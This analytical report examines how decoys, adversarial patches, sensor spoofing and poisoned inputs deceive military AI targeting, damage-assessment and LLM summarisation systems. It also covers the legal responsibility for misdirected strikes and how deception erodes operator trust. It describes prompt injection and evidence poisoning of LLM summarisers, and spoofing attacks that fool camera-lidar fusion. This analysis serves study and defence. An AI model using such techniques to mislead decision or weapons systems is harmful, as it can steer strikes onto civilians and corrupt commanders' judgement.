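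More interceptors may help more than a better classifier. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so 60 more would cost $150,000. Even without a classifier, the defenders in the illustration could then send one at every drone, and only five armed drones would get through. But each interceptor would need a crew in the right place and would have to be fast enough to catch its target. Russia's jet-powered drones are several times faster than the older Shaheds, and RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* says they have outpaced Ukraine's cheap interceptors.

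Ukraine shot down nearly 60 percent of the jet-powered Geran-4 drones over three months, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. That rate is for the whole defence, but if each interceptor in the illustration hit only 60 percent of the time, the number getting through would be 26 without decoys, 38 with them and 31 with the classifier. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that the jets lack the older drones' main advantage, their low price. Even so, Russia launched more than 4,000 of them in October 2026, nearly as many as its propeller-driven drones. Russia changes the Geran's design within weeks of learning something in combat, according to CSIS (2026), so any fixed estimate of a decoy's value will soon be out of date.

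### Software that summarises reports for commanders

A commander may see only a language model's summary of the original reports. Summarizing software often searches a collection of documents and gives the model the ones that seem relevant. An enemy who gets a false report into the collection can influence the summary without tampering with the model. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of civilian systems, calls this an evidence-level attack. It adds that language models make false text easy to produce and reword, so one false claim can appear in several reports that look unrelated.

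People and software may treat each repetition of a report as fresh confirmation. Suppose staff think there is a 20 percent chance that a building is a headquarters, or odds of 1 to 4. An honest report identifying it as a headquarters is three times as likely if the building is one as if it isn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the probability to 87 percent. If all three repeat one source, the odds only triple, and the probability rises to 43 percent. A summary that states that three reports agree, without tracing their origin, could lead staff to target a building they should still doubt.

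An enemy can also use prompt injection, planting text that the model treats as an instruction. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) considers allies who train a shared model without pooling their secret data. It describes four potential attacks: extracting secrets, taking intelligence without contributing any, creating blind spots in the model and spreading false information through it. These attacks are hypothetical, and it is hard to find public measurements of how often they would change a military decision.

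In principle, this point of entry offers the best chance of catching the deception, because a person still has to decide and can ask for the original reports or send a drone to look. An officer who approves without checking loses that chance. Checking also carries risks, as when the false radio call at Pokrovsk drew Russian soldiers out of their trench.

### Guidance in the last seconds of flight

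A camera-guided weapon steers by keeping its target at a chosen place in the picture. The guidance software has to calculate the target's position, but it need not check again what the target is. If an operator has locked the weapon onto a dummy, better guidance only makes it more likely to hit the dummy.

An enemy who starts the deception after the lock has to act early enough for the weapon to turn. A weapon that accelerates sideways at a rate a moves sideways in time t by

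½ × a × t²

A weapon accelerating sideways at 10 metres per second squared needs one second to move five metres. To miss by that distance, a drone flying at 30 metres per second must start turning at least 30 metres from the target, and a jet-powered one at 800 km/h must start about 220 metres away. A painted pattern would have to deceive the faster weapon from much farther away, where the pattern looks smaller. AttrackZone, tested on civilian trackers, could take about three seconds just to move the tracking box.

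Some weapons fly to preset coordinates and don't look for a target. Delo.ua's *Миллиарды на воздушный террор* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found an optical system called Susanin on newer Geran drones. Susanin compares the ground below with stored pictures so that the drone can navigate without satellites, but it does not by itself let the drone choose targets. A dummy launcher would therefore have to deceive the staff who chose the coordinates beforehand.

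The crews of Ukraine's interceptor drones check the target again after launch. Radar can guide an interceptor to the right area, but the pilot has to find and identify the target through the camera, according to Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*. The pilot may therefore recognise a decoy that fooled the radar, although fog, rain and low cloud make this harder. But by then the crew has launched an interceptor and spent time on the chase, which may be all that the decoy was meant to achieve.

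### Damage assessment and the second strike

Software can grade the damage from an attack by comparing images taken before and after it. Most public research on this concerns natural disasters. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) shows buildings graded from undamaged to destroyed, and finds that the literature defines damage inconsistently. Military assessment is harder because the assessor must judge whether a weapon such as a launcher can still fire, and neither scorch marks nor an intact exterior settles that.

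An enemy can exploit either error. In another example with invented figures, each strike has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, so a first round against 100 real launchers destroys about 70. If the software correctly recognises 90 percent of the 30 survivors as intact, a second round against those 27 destroys about 19 more, bringing the total to 89. If the survivors' crews imitate damage so well that the software recognises only 20 percent of them as intact, the second round targets six launchers and the total is about 74.

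Making wrecks look intact leads the air force to strike them again. If the software mistakes 10 percent of the 70 wrecks for working launchers, the air force wastes seven missiles. If disguise raises the error rate to 80 percent, it wastes 56. A needless second strike may also kill people who have come to help the wounded. If the target was a dummy, even an accurate report that it has burned leads staff to believe that the enemy has one launcher fewer.

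Published attacks on damage-assessment software are hard to find. The related *GeoThreat* (2026) attacks models that interpret satellite images and answer in words. It uses several models together to design changes to the images that are meant to mislead other models too. But a launcher crew would struggle to reproduce such changes on the ground.

### Who is responsible for a misdirected strike

If a pattern on a roof leads a drone to attack a house, both sides can deny having chosen the house, because the side that painted the pattern fired nothing and the side that launched the drone did not intend to hit civilians. International humanitarian law places most of its duties on whoever carries out an attack. The attacker must check that the target is lawful, avoid excessive civilian harm and take practical steps to reduce civilian harm. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Jonathan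 Kwik (2024) asks when the deceiver should bear those duties.

Many lawyers already count a cyber operation as an attack if the people behind it could foresee that it would injure people or damage property. Kwik applies the same reasoning to adversarial examples and poisoning, so a sticker could count as an attack even though it is not violent in itself.

| What the deceiver wants the enemy's system to do | Is the deception an attack? |
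| --- | --- |
| Fire on the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Fire at false targets, wherever they appear | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the deceiver's forces | No, unless a broader reading counts serious harm to the enemy's military operations |
| Make more mistakes of any kind | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

An army that makes a drone see imaginary tanks in an open field might foresee no civilian harm. In a town, it would have to expect some of the shots to hit residents, and Kwik would require it to weigh that harm as if it were firing the shots itself. Poisoning a model is less likely to count as an attack, because months may pass before anyone uses the model, and the poisoner can't predict where. A backdoor is the most likely to count, because whoever shows the model the trigger controls when and where the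 error occurs.

Even when the deceiver counts as the attacker, the drone's owner must still monitor the system, protect civilians from it and make it reasonably resistant to deception. Kwik limits this to deceptions that the owner could foresee and identify. A deceiver who isn't legally attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to assess whether the harm to them would be excessive.

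No treaty deals specifically with these deceptions, and other experts draw the line differently. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of specialists, transfers an attacker's duties to someone who interferes with a weapon to direct it at chosen targets, at civilians or indiscriminately. If the person only foresees indiscriminate fire, the manual suggests that those duties stay with the weapon's owner. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, compares some countermeasures to a parry in fencing, because someone who deflects a weapon without choosing where it lands has not taken it over. Kwik goes further because the owner often can't see a calculated pattern, so if the deceiver has no duty to protect civilians from it, perhaps nobody will protect them in practice.

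That reasoning is persuasive for a deceiver who knows what the pattern will do, but it is hard to limit to AI. Kwik treats most ordinary decoys as lawful ruses and holds the side that fires responsible for the result. A radar decoy can be just as hard to recognise as an adversarial patch, and the harm from placing one beside a school is just as foreseeable. If the duties transfer because the owner cannot see the trick, some traditional decoys should transfer them too. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also a vague standard, as Kwik concedes, and a deceiver will rarely know the enemy's model well enough to predict its mistakes.

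A ruse misleads the enemy without breaking the law of war. Camouflage, dummies and false radio signals are normally ruses. Perfidy means persuading the enemy that the law requires it to protect someone, intending to betray that trust. Soldiers who pretend to be Red Cross staff to get close and attack commit perfidy.

It is unclear whether soldiers commit perfidy when only software classifies them as Red Cross staff. Kwik prefers the view that the rule concerns deceiving a human, and that a machine merely executes its program. He acknowledges the opposing argument that a weapon extends its owner's will, so deceiving it deceives the owner. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the false label and cancels a strike. Kwik notes in his article for the Lieber Institute that intent is another difficulty, because the soldiers may know only that the pattern stops the drone from firing,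 not which label it produces.

He is also inclined to think that making software detect nonexistent civilians on the roof of an arms depot is not human shielding, since it puts no real civilian in danger, though he considers the opposite view reasonable. But the deception may endanger civilians later, because an army that has repeatedly called off strikes over nonexistent civilians may give less weight to a warning about real ones.

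## How deception changes operators' trust

An army that has called off strikes because its software reported nonexistent civilians may start to doubt the software, and may still doubt it when the civilians are real. Sceptics of attacks designed to fool AI expect people to catch the deceptions that software misses. That works only if people check the software's output and trust it about as much as its accuracy warrants. Deception can disrupt both the checking and the trust, allowing an attacker to target the human check as well as the software.

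### Too much trust and too little

Operators over-rely on a system when they accept its output more readily than its accuracy justifies. They might attack a farm truck because the screen labels it a launcher, or overlook a launcher in plain view because the screen shows no alert. Psychologists call both mistakes automation bias. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting output that the operator had good reason to accept. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability in the current conditions. A crew with calibrated trust would rely on a good detector over open desert but question its output over a wood that the enemy has filled with decoys.

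Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the operator does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, conclude that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. A gunner with ten seconds to decide may follow a system he distrusts because he has nothing better.

A deceiver can get a decoy past a crew that trusts the system too much to check it, or cause so many false alarms that a careful crew stops reading alerts. *Position* (2025) points out that an attack on a model both causes an error and leads users to see the model as unreliable, which prompts them to stop consulting it. Most research on such attacks measures only whether the model's output changed.

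An automated aid's good record can make operators' over-reliance on it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Comiter expected an enemy to save a working attack for when it mattered most. If the review is right, the crew would also be least watchful by then.

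### How decoys spoil good alerts

In this invented illustration, a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. It finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 980 objects:

- 20 × 0.9 = 18 correct alerts
- 980 × 0.02 = 19.6 false alerts
- 18 / (18 + 19.6) ≈ 48 percent of alerts are right

The enemy then adds 60 decoys, half of which fool the detector. That makes 30 more false alerts:

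- 18 / (18 + 49.6) ≈ 27 percent of alerts are right

| | Without decoys | With 60 decoys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | 19.6 | 49.6 |
| Alerts that are right | 48% | 27% |
| All objects judged correctly | 98% | 95% |

The detector is unchanged and still finds as many real targets as before, but almost three in four of its alerts are now wrong. A display that showed only the detector's overall accuracy would hide this almost completely.

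Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that, according to earlier reviews, an aid does more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. He questions whether that threshold applies to identifying vehicles on a battlefield. The threshold also can't be compared directly with the 27 percent, because reliability usually counts all of an aid's judgements, including the objects it rightly ignores. By that measure the detector is far above the threshold, but this doesn't make its alerts any more dependable for the crew.

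The crew would be wrong to ignore the alerts, because a flagged object has a 27 percent chance of being a target, against 0.2 percent for an unflagged one. The crew should check each alert, but that takes time. Suppose it has time for 38 checks, which was enough to cover every alert before the decoys arrived. It can now check just over half of the 68 alerts and will find about 10 targets instead of 18. The decoys make it miss eight targets even though it trusts the system as much as it should. If it ignored the alerts altogether, it would miss all 18.

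How easily people reach that point is uncertain. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, research indicates that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do, which encourages designers to accept more false alarms. In a pharmacy, though, a false alarm is a minor disruption. A missile crew that has destroyed a friendly aircraft because of a false alarm will probably lose more trust after the next one.

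### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system produced both false targets itself, without enemy deception, but the cases show how operators and their commanders react to false targets.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down the aircraft in only about one sortie in 20,000, but friendly aircraft still accounted for 18 percent of the 11 engagements American units made. As in the invented example, real targets were so rare that even infrequent errors made up a large share of the alerts.

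John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, helped investigate the human side of the shootdowns. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that this information did not reach operator training. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units had developed a culture of "trusting the system without question".

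In the first shootdown, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor locked onto the F-18.

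Commanders had added the human check because of the first error. It failed because the officer didn't know, or forgot in the rush, what the machine would do with his order.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from the campaign. Within about 30 days, the Army had gone from trusting the system without question to hardly using it. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. An enemy who could cause such errors deliberately might gain more from the resulting ban than from the loss of the aircraft.

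People also made mistakes that did not involve Patriot's software. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had targeted him, assumed it belonged to the enemy, and fired a missile at a Patriot battery.

The remedy depends on what caused the shootdowns. Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the accidents to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. Ding attributes the cruiser USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner to the same flaws. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a case of under-reliance, saying that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The first remedy is better software and procurement on Ding's account, and a crew that knows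 when to believe its existing software on Kahn and colleagues' account.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control. Hawley doubts that people can do the job, because they are very poor at watching a screen for hours and then intervening within a minute. He argues that a badly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice. He also warns that a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on too much control. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and added similar incidents to their training. Hawley reported in 2017 that such errors still happened in tests, particularly when events went off-script, so a competent deceiver would try to create unexpected situations.

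### Following wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

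The pattern is plausible, but switching isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five (53 percent) in the practice rounds, where guessing would have averaged 50 percent, so they had good reason to take advice. The top of the curve is also based on just 25 participants, those who answered both questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

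| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for practice scores and AI background. This is encouraging for relying on people to check the AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

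The high rates reported for under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, are probably inflated, perhaps by a lot. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But each cadet did five easier tasks, each with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, which gives an expected total of about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who started with the right answer and kept it were counted as rejecting correct advice.

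Other simulations found more over-reliance. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random feedback from an AI cut people's accuracy in identifying threats by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying someone as an enemy. If crews behave the same way, a deceiver would find it easier to talk them out of a justified attack than into a wrongful one. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) reports that people were likely to confirm false targets from a system described to them as an expert.

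Fatigue may make operators worse at checking what software flags. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested software that marked possible underwater threats. The software did not improve detection when people were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms. An operator who is sure of a false alarm is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

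None of these experiments included an opponent. The advice was wrong by design or at random, whereas an enemy would choose when and where to make it wrong.

### Trust after visible errors and deliberate attacks

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

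That last result complicates efforts to repair trust by explaining errors. Suppose a crew learns that its detector flagged a haystack because of an odd shadow. The crew may keep trusting the detector through the next few false alarms, assuming that shadows caused those too, when the enemy has by then put out decoys.

Deliberate attacks on a model can also lower people's reliance on it, depending on when the attacks occur. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked 225 online workers to identify birds in photographs as one of nine kinds. Each worker answered, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. Without attacks, the AI was 96 percent accurate. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers used full knowledge of the model to digitally alter five pictures to mislead it. They picked the five at random for some workers and picked ones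 that people found easy for the rest. The last 10 tasks had no attacks, and the AI got all of them right.

Workers who had seen the AI fail on easy pictures relied on it significantly less in the last 10 tasks than workers who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). Their stated trust was also lower, but only marginally (p = 0.07). Whether the AI's wrong answers were plausible or far-fetched made no significant difference. Easy failures probably reduced reliance more because people judge an adviser by the questions they can answer themselves. A crew will notice if a detector labels an obvious tractor a launcher, but may never learn that it misclassified a distant blur.

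The timing of the attacks had a small effect, explaining only about 2 percent of the variation in reliance. It made no significant difference to a third measure, how often workers switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Because every group experienced attacks, the experiment also can't show how much they reduced reliance overall. The task, naming birds for $1.20, has little in common with defending an airfield. Still, the experiment used deliberate attacks and tested the effect of their timing, which is rare in this literature. Comparable public experiments with serving weapons crews are hard to find.

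An attacker in the field would also have less choice than Lu and colleagues, who knew from a pilot study which pictures people found easy and could alter any picture. An army can choose where to put its decoys, but it can only guess which ones the enemy's crew will see clearly.

Trust seems to recover more slowly than accuracy. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people classified images with advice from a mock AI. Their trust fell when the advice got worse and did not fully recover when it improved. A short deception could therefore have a lasting effect on trust, at least in the laboratory. It is unknown how long the effect would last in a real unit, where crews rotate and commanders can order them to use a system.

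### Explanations, confidence scores and pauses

Telling people to be careful may not help. *Interacting with fallible AI* also tried to make people distrust wrong advice, but their performance didn't improve. More trust isn't a solution either. Among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, those who trusted the AI more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at sticking to their own judgement when the AI was wrong. An interface that raises or lowers trust across the board therefore reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

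Adjusting the interface to the user's trust looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this on lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The system gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent. Forced pauses at suitable moments also reduced over-reliance, but a crew facing a ballistic missile may not have time for them.

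An enemy might also corrupt the AI's explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026), a civilian study of more than 200 people, found that misleading explanations did not substantially reduce trust in the AI, even though its answers were wrong. A deceived model's explanation may just give the crew reasons to believe the deception. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. A drone crew's display might, for example, show the original picture before the AI's label.

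Deception can also distort confidence scores, because they come from the model under attack. If the model labels a painted launcher a cargo truck with a confidence of 0.59, the low score may prompt the crew to look again. If better paint raises the score to 0.95, the display reassures them. Confidence scores can therefore help with ordinary doubtful cases and weak deceptions, but strong deceptions may produce high scores that lead operators to trust the wrong label.

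The cadets did take into account the adviser's test record, which comes from outside the model. They switched their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. This pattern is close to what calibrated trust requires. But a test record compiled before the enemy built its new decoys is little evidence of how the system will handle them, so a crew that sensibly respects testing could still trust the system too much.

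### When losing trust is correct

Much of this research treats lower trust as damage, but a crew under deception has good reason to trust its system less. In the example with 60 decoys, the share of correct alerts really has fallen from 48 to 27 percent. If the crew had to act on an alert without checking, it should fire only if

p × G > (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance that the alert is right, G is the gain from hitting a real target and H is the harm from firing at something else. At 48 percent, the gain has to be about 1.1 times the harm. At 27 percent, it has to be almost 2.8 times. A crew that would fire in the first case and refuses in the second has adjusted correctly, although an experimenter who measured only its reliance would record a decline.

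The same objection applies to Lu and colleagues' study. The workers had watched the AI fail on as many as five of 16 pictures, and they weren't told that the attacks had ended. Their caution led to fewer correct answers in the last 10 tasks, but it wasn't unreasonable. Continued low trust may also be sensible after an AI improves, because its advice could get worse again.

The objection holds for the crew facing the decoys, but distrust tends to spread further than the deception. A crew fooled in one wood may ignore the same detector over open ground where there are no decoys, and the Air Force's ban covered every Patriot unit in the campaign. Operators can limit their distrust to the places where deception is happening only if they know where those are. An alert raised when two sensors disagree could show them, though it would add one more alert to check.

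Operators also have to know when the deception has stopped. A crew could test its detector every morning on friendly vehicles parked at known positions. That would show whether the model still recognises a vehicle, but not whether the enemy has removed its decoys.

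## Whether combining sensors stops deception

A second kind of sensor could expose a deception that a morning test on parked vehicles would miss. If radar detects a large metal object where the camera's detector reports nothing, the crew has a reason to look again. People who doubt that attacks designed for AI are a serious danger often point to sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one estimate. They argue that paint that fools a camera should have little effect on a radar. Their opponents reply that the fusion software can itself be attacked, and that it can let one corrupted sensor override the sound ones.

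### Raw data, learned features and final decisions

| Type of fusion | What the software combines | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw data (early fusion) | Measurements, such as laser points matched to camera pixels | A separate result for each sensor, which would show where an error began |
| Learned features | Patterns that a network has extracted from each sensor's data | A readable record of how much each sensor counted |
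| Final decisions (late fusion) | Finished detections, each with a label, a position and a score | Evidence that each sensor's software discarded as too weak |

Combining raw data preserves the most information, but it requires precisely aligned sensors and a lot of computing power, according to *SoK*, a 2026 review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Cheng, Choi and colleagues explain in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) that most current driving models combine learned features instead because this performs better. But learned weights then decide how much each sensor counts at a given place, and Cao, Jaber and colleagues point out in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) that nobody can audit those weights.

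A system that combines each sensor's decisions is easier to check than one that combines their raw data. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers can replace one sensor's software without retraining the rest and can write safety rules by hand. But weak evidence is lost before the decisions are combined. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a launcher at a given spot, and that a faint radar echo and a half-hidden shape in the camera picture would each raise it to 40 percent. If each sensor's software reports only what is more likely than not, neither clue is reported. If the clues are independent, together they would have raised the chance to 80 percent.

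### Adding evidence, and counting it twice

The 80 percent comes from Bayes' rule for adding evidence, which multiplies the odds (here 1 to 9, for a 10 percent chance), as in the example of the reported headquarters:

odds after = odds before × L(1) × L(2) × … × L(n)

Each L is the chance of that sensor's reading if a launcher is there, divided by the chance of the same reading if there is none. Each reading in the example has an L of 6, so the odds become 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, or 4 to 1.

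For another illustration, take a camera, a radar and a radio receiver that each detect a real launcher 90 percent of the time and report a nonexistent one 5 percent of the time. A detection has an L of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and a failure to detect has an L of 0.1 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105. If paint hides the launcher from the camera but the other two sensors detect it, the odds are

1/9 × 18 × 18 × 0.105 ≈ 3.8

or a probability of 79 percent. Fusion has worked as its supporters hope, because two sound sensors outweigh the deceived one.

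Sensors that share a cause of error distort this calculation, as do reports that repeat one source. Suppose that four-fifths of the false reports from the camera and the radar come from dummies with a metal body as well as the right shape, which deceive both sensors. When no launcher is there, both sensors report one about 4 percent of the time, instead of the 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent expected if their errors were independent. The true L for the two reports together is about 0.81 / 0.04 ≈ 20, but software that assumes independence uses 18 × 18 = 324. If the initial probability of a launcher is 10 percent, the software raises it to 97 percent, but the correct figure is 69 percent.

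A majority vote has the same weakness. If three independent sensors each miss 10 percent of the time, at least two of them miss together in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent of cases. Now add a 5 percent chance of something that blinds all three, such as a hiding place under a bridge:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077

The vote now fails about 7.7 percent of the time, partly because each sensor misses 14.5 percent of the time instead of 10. But if each sensor still missed 10 percent of the time and the shared cause were behind half of those misses, the vote would fail 5.8 percent of the time, twice as often as with independent sensors. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this difference, because the measured miss rate would be 10 percent in both cases.

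### RAND's case for fusion and the Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues recommended combining sensors because an enemy would then have to deceive several kinds at once. In their scenario, a printed patch on Red's asset would fool neither the synthetic aperture radar nor the software that processes intercepted signals. They described adversarial attacks as limited to one kind of sensor. That was already an overstatement in 2022, because researchers had deceived a car's camera and lidar with the same object. The three sensors in the RAND scenario have less in common than a camera and a lidar, which are both affected by an object's shape, because a radio receiver responds only to transmissions. But the receiver can't detect a launcher crew that keeps radio silence, so in practice Blue may have only two useful sensors.

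RAND supported this advice with a case study of the fatal Uber crash instead of an experiment. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with lidar, radar and a camera hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road. No attacker was involved. According to RAND's reading of the official investigation, the car's software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact and erased her track history each time, so it had too little data to predict that she would cross the car's path. Whenever it classified her as "other", it assumed she was not moving. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

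Zhang and colleagues conclude that several sensors can fail on the same unusual case, which would defeat a majority vote. But the crash they discuss is weak evidence about voting because, by their own account, the car apparently did not combine its sensors and relied on individual ones as detections appeared. The crash is better evidence about the danger of losing an object's tracking history when its label changes. In a weapons chain with that flaw, a pattern that made a launcher's label flicker between "launcher" and "cargo truck" could prevent the software from building a track. Most tests would count such a pattern as a partly failed attack, since the detector still labels the launcher correctly much of the time.

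### Attacks on cars with cameras and lidar

Fusion relies on at least one sensor being right. In 2021, Cao and colleagues tried to fool both camera and lidar with a single printed object. Paint barely affects a lidar, but a changed shape alters both the laser returns and the camera picture. The team therefore calculated deformed versions of ordinary objects that neither detector would recognise, such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn.

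On recorded road scenes, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against fusion software from two open-source driving systems. Objects designed to fool one fusion algorithm also fooled another about 75 percent of the time. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The best defence the team tried still let the attack succeed 66 percent of the time. The physical evidence is thinner. A printed object evaded a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames, but the physical test with both sensors used a miniature setup, where the object evaded both at 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions. The team also had full knowledge of the models and tested only fusion that used hand-written rules. An attacker has more freedom to shape a small object like a cone than a launcher, which has to remain a working truck.

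Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that fusion can stop attacks that inject false lidar points without regard to the camera image. These attacks generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three fusion algorithms. A fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

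They then exploited the fact that one camera shows an object's direction but not its distance. A box around a car in the picture is consistent with a car anywhere in a widening corridor from the camera, called a frustum. False lidar points inside this corridor, behind or in front of the real car, therefore agree with the picture. In one example, 20 false points about seven metres behind a car made the software place the car there, although the real car had returned 238 points.

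All eight algorithms were vulnerable to this attack, including five that combined camera and lidar. In simulation, the attack could create a false detection near almost every car 15 to 40 metres away. This result is an upper bound, because the team counted a car as vulnerable if any of the many combinations of distance and number of points worked. With real equipment, the team placed false points behind a car and moved them steadily farther away, but it did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the car and the spoofing device moving.

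The same geometry should apply to a drone that carries a camera and a radar side by side. If a jammer on the launcher delays its copies of the radar's pulse, the false echoes appear directly behind the launcher, where the camera cannot show that they are false. A second drone with a view from the side could expose the error, because the two lines of sight cross at only one point.

Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, leaving the lidar data accurate. They calculated patches for six fusion models and one camera-only model. A patch on a target cut its detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. On two of the fusion models, a patch on the road also hid nearby objects that it didn't touch, cutting the overall accuracy score from 0.824 to 0.353. Another fusion model still detected everything around a patch on the road.

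This is strong evidence that one corrupted sensor can override a sound one. Models that use lidar alone generally outperform those that use a camera alone on this task, so the lidar data probably contained enough information to find most of the hidden cars. The fusion models missed those cars because they had learned to depend on both sensors. A rule that accepted a detection from either sensor would have kept any cars that separate lidar software found, but it would also have accepted every phantom that fooled only the lidar.

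### The newest results

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models that combine cameras with radar, which is closer than lidar to what many military aircraft carry. The tests used recorded driving data and disturbed one sensor at a time, with eight kinds of blur or lens distortion for the camera pictures and three disturbances for the radar data. None of these required knowledge of the models. Moderate camera disturbances severely damaged both object detection and distance estimates. The radar disturbances did much less harm, especially to detection.

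Zhou and colleagues explain that the models depend heavily on detailed camera pictures and filter or discount the sparser radar data. This makes the models resistant to false radar data, but it also means they can't rely on radar when the camera fails. The size of the gap between camera and radar is uncertain, because there is no common scale for comparing a blurred picture with a disturbed set of radar points.

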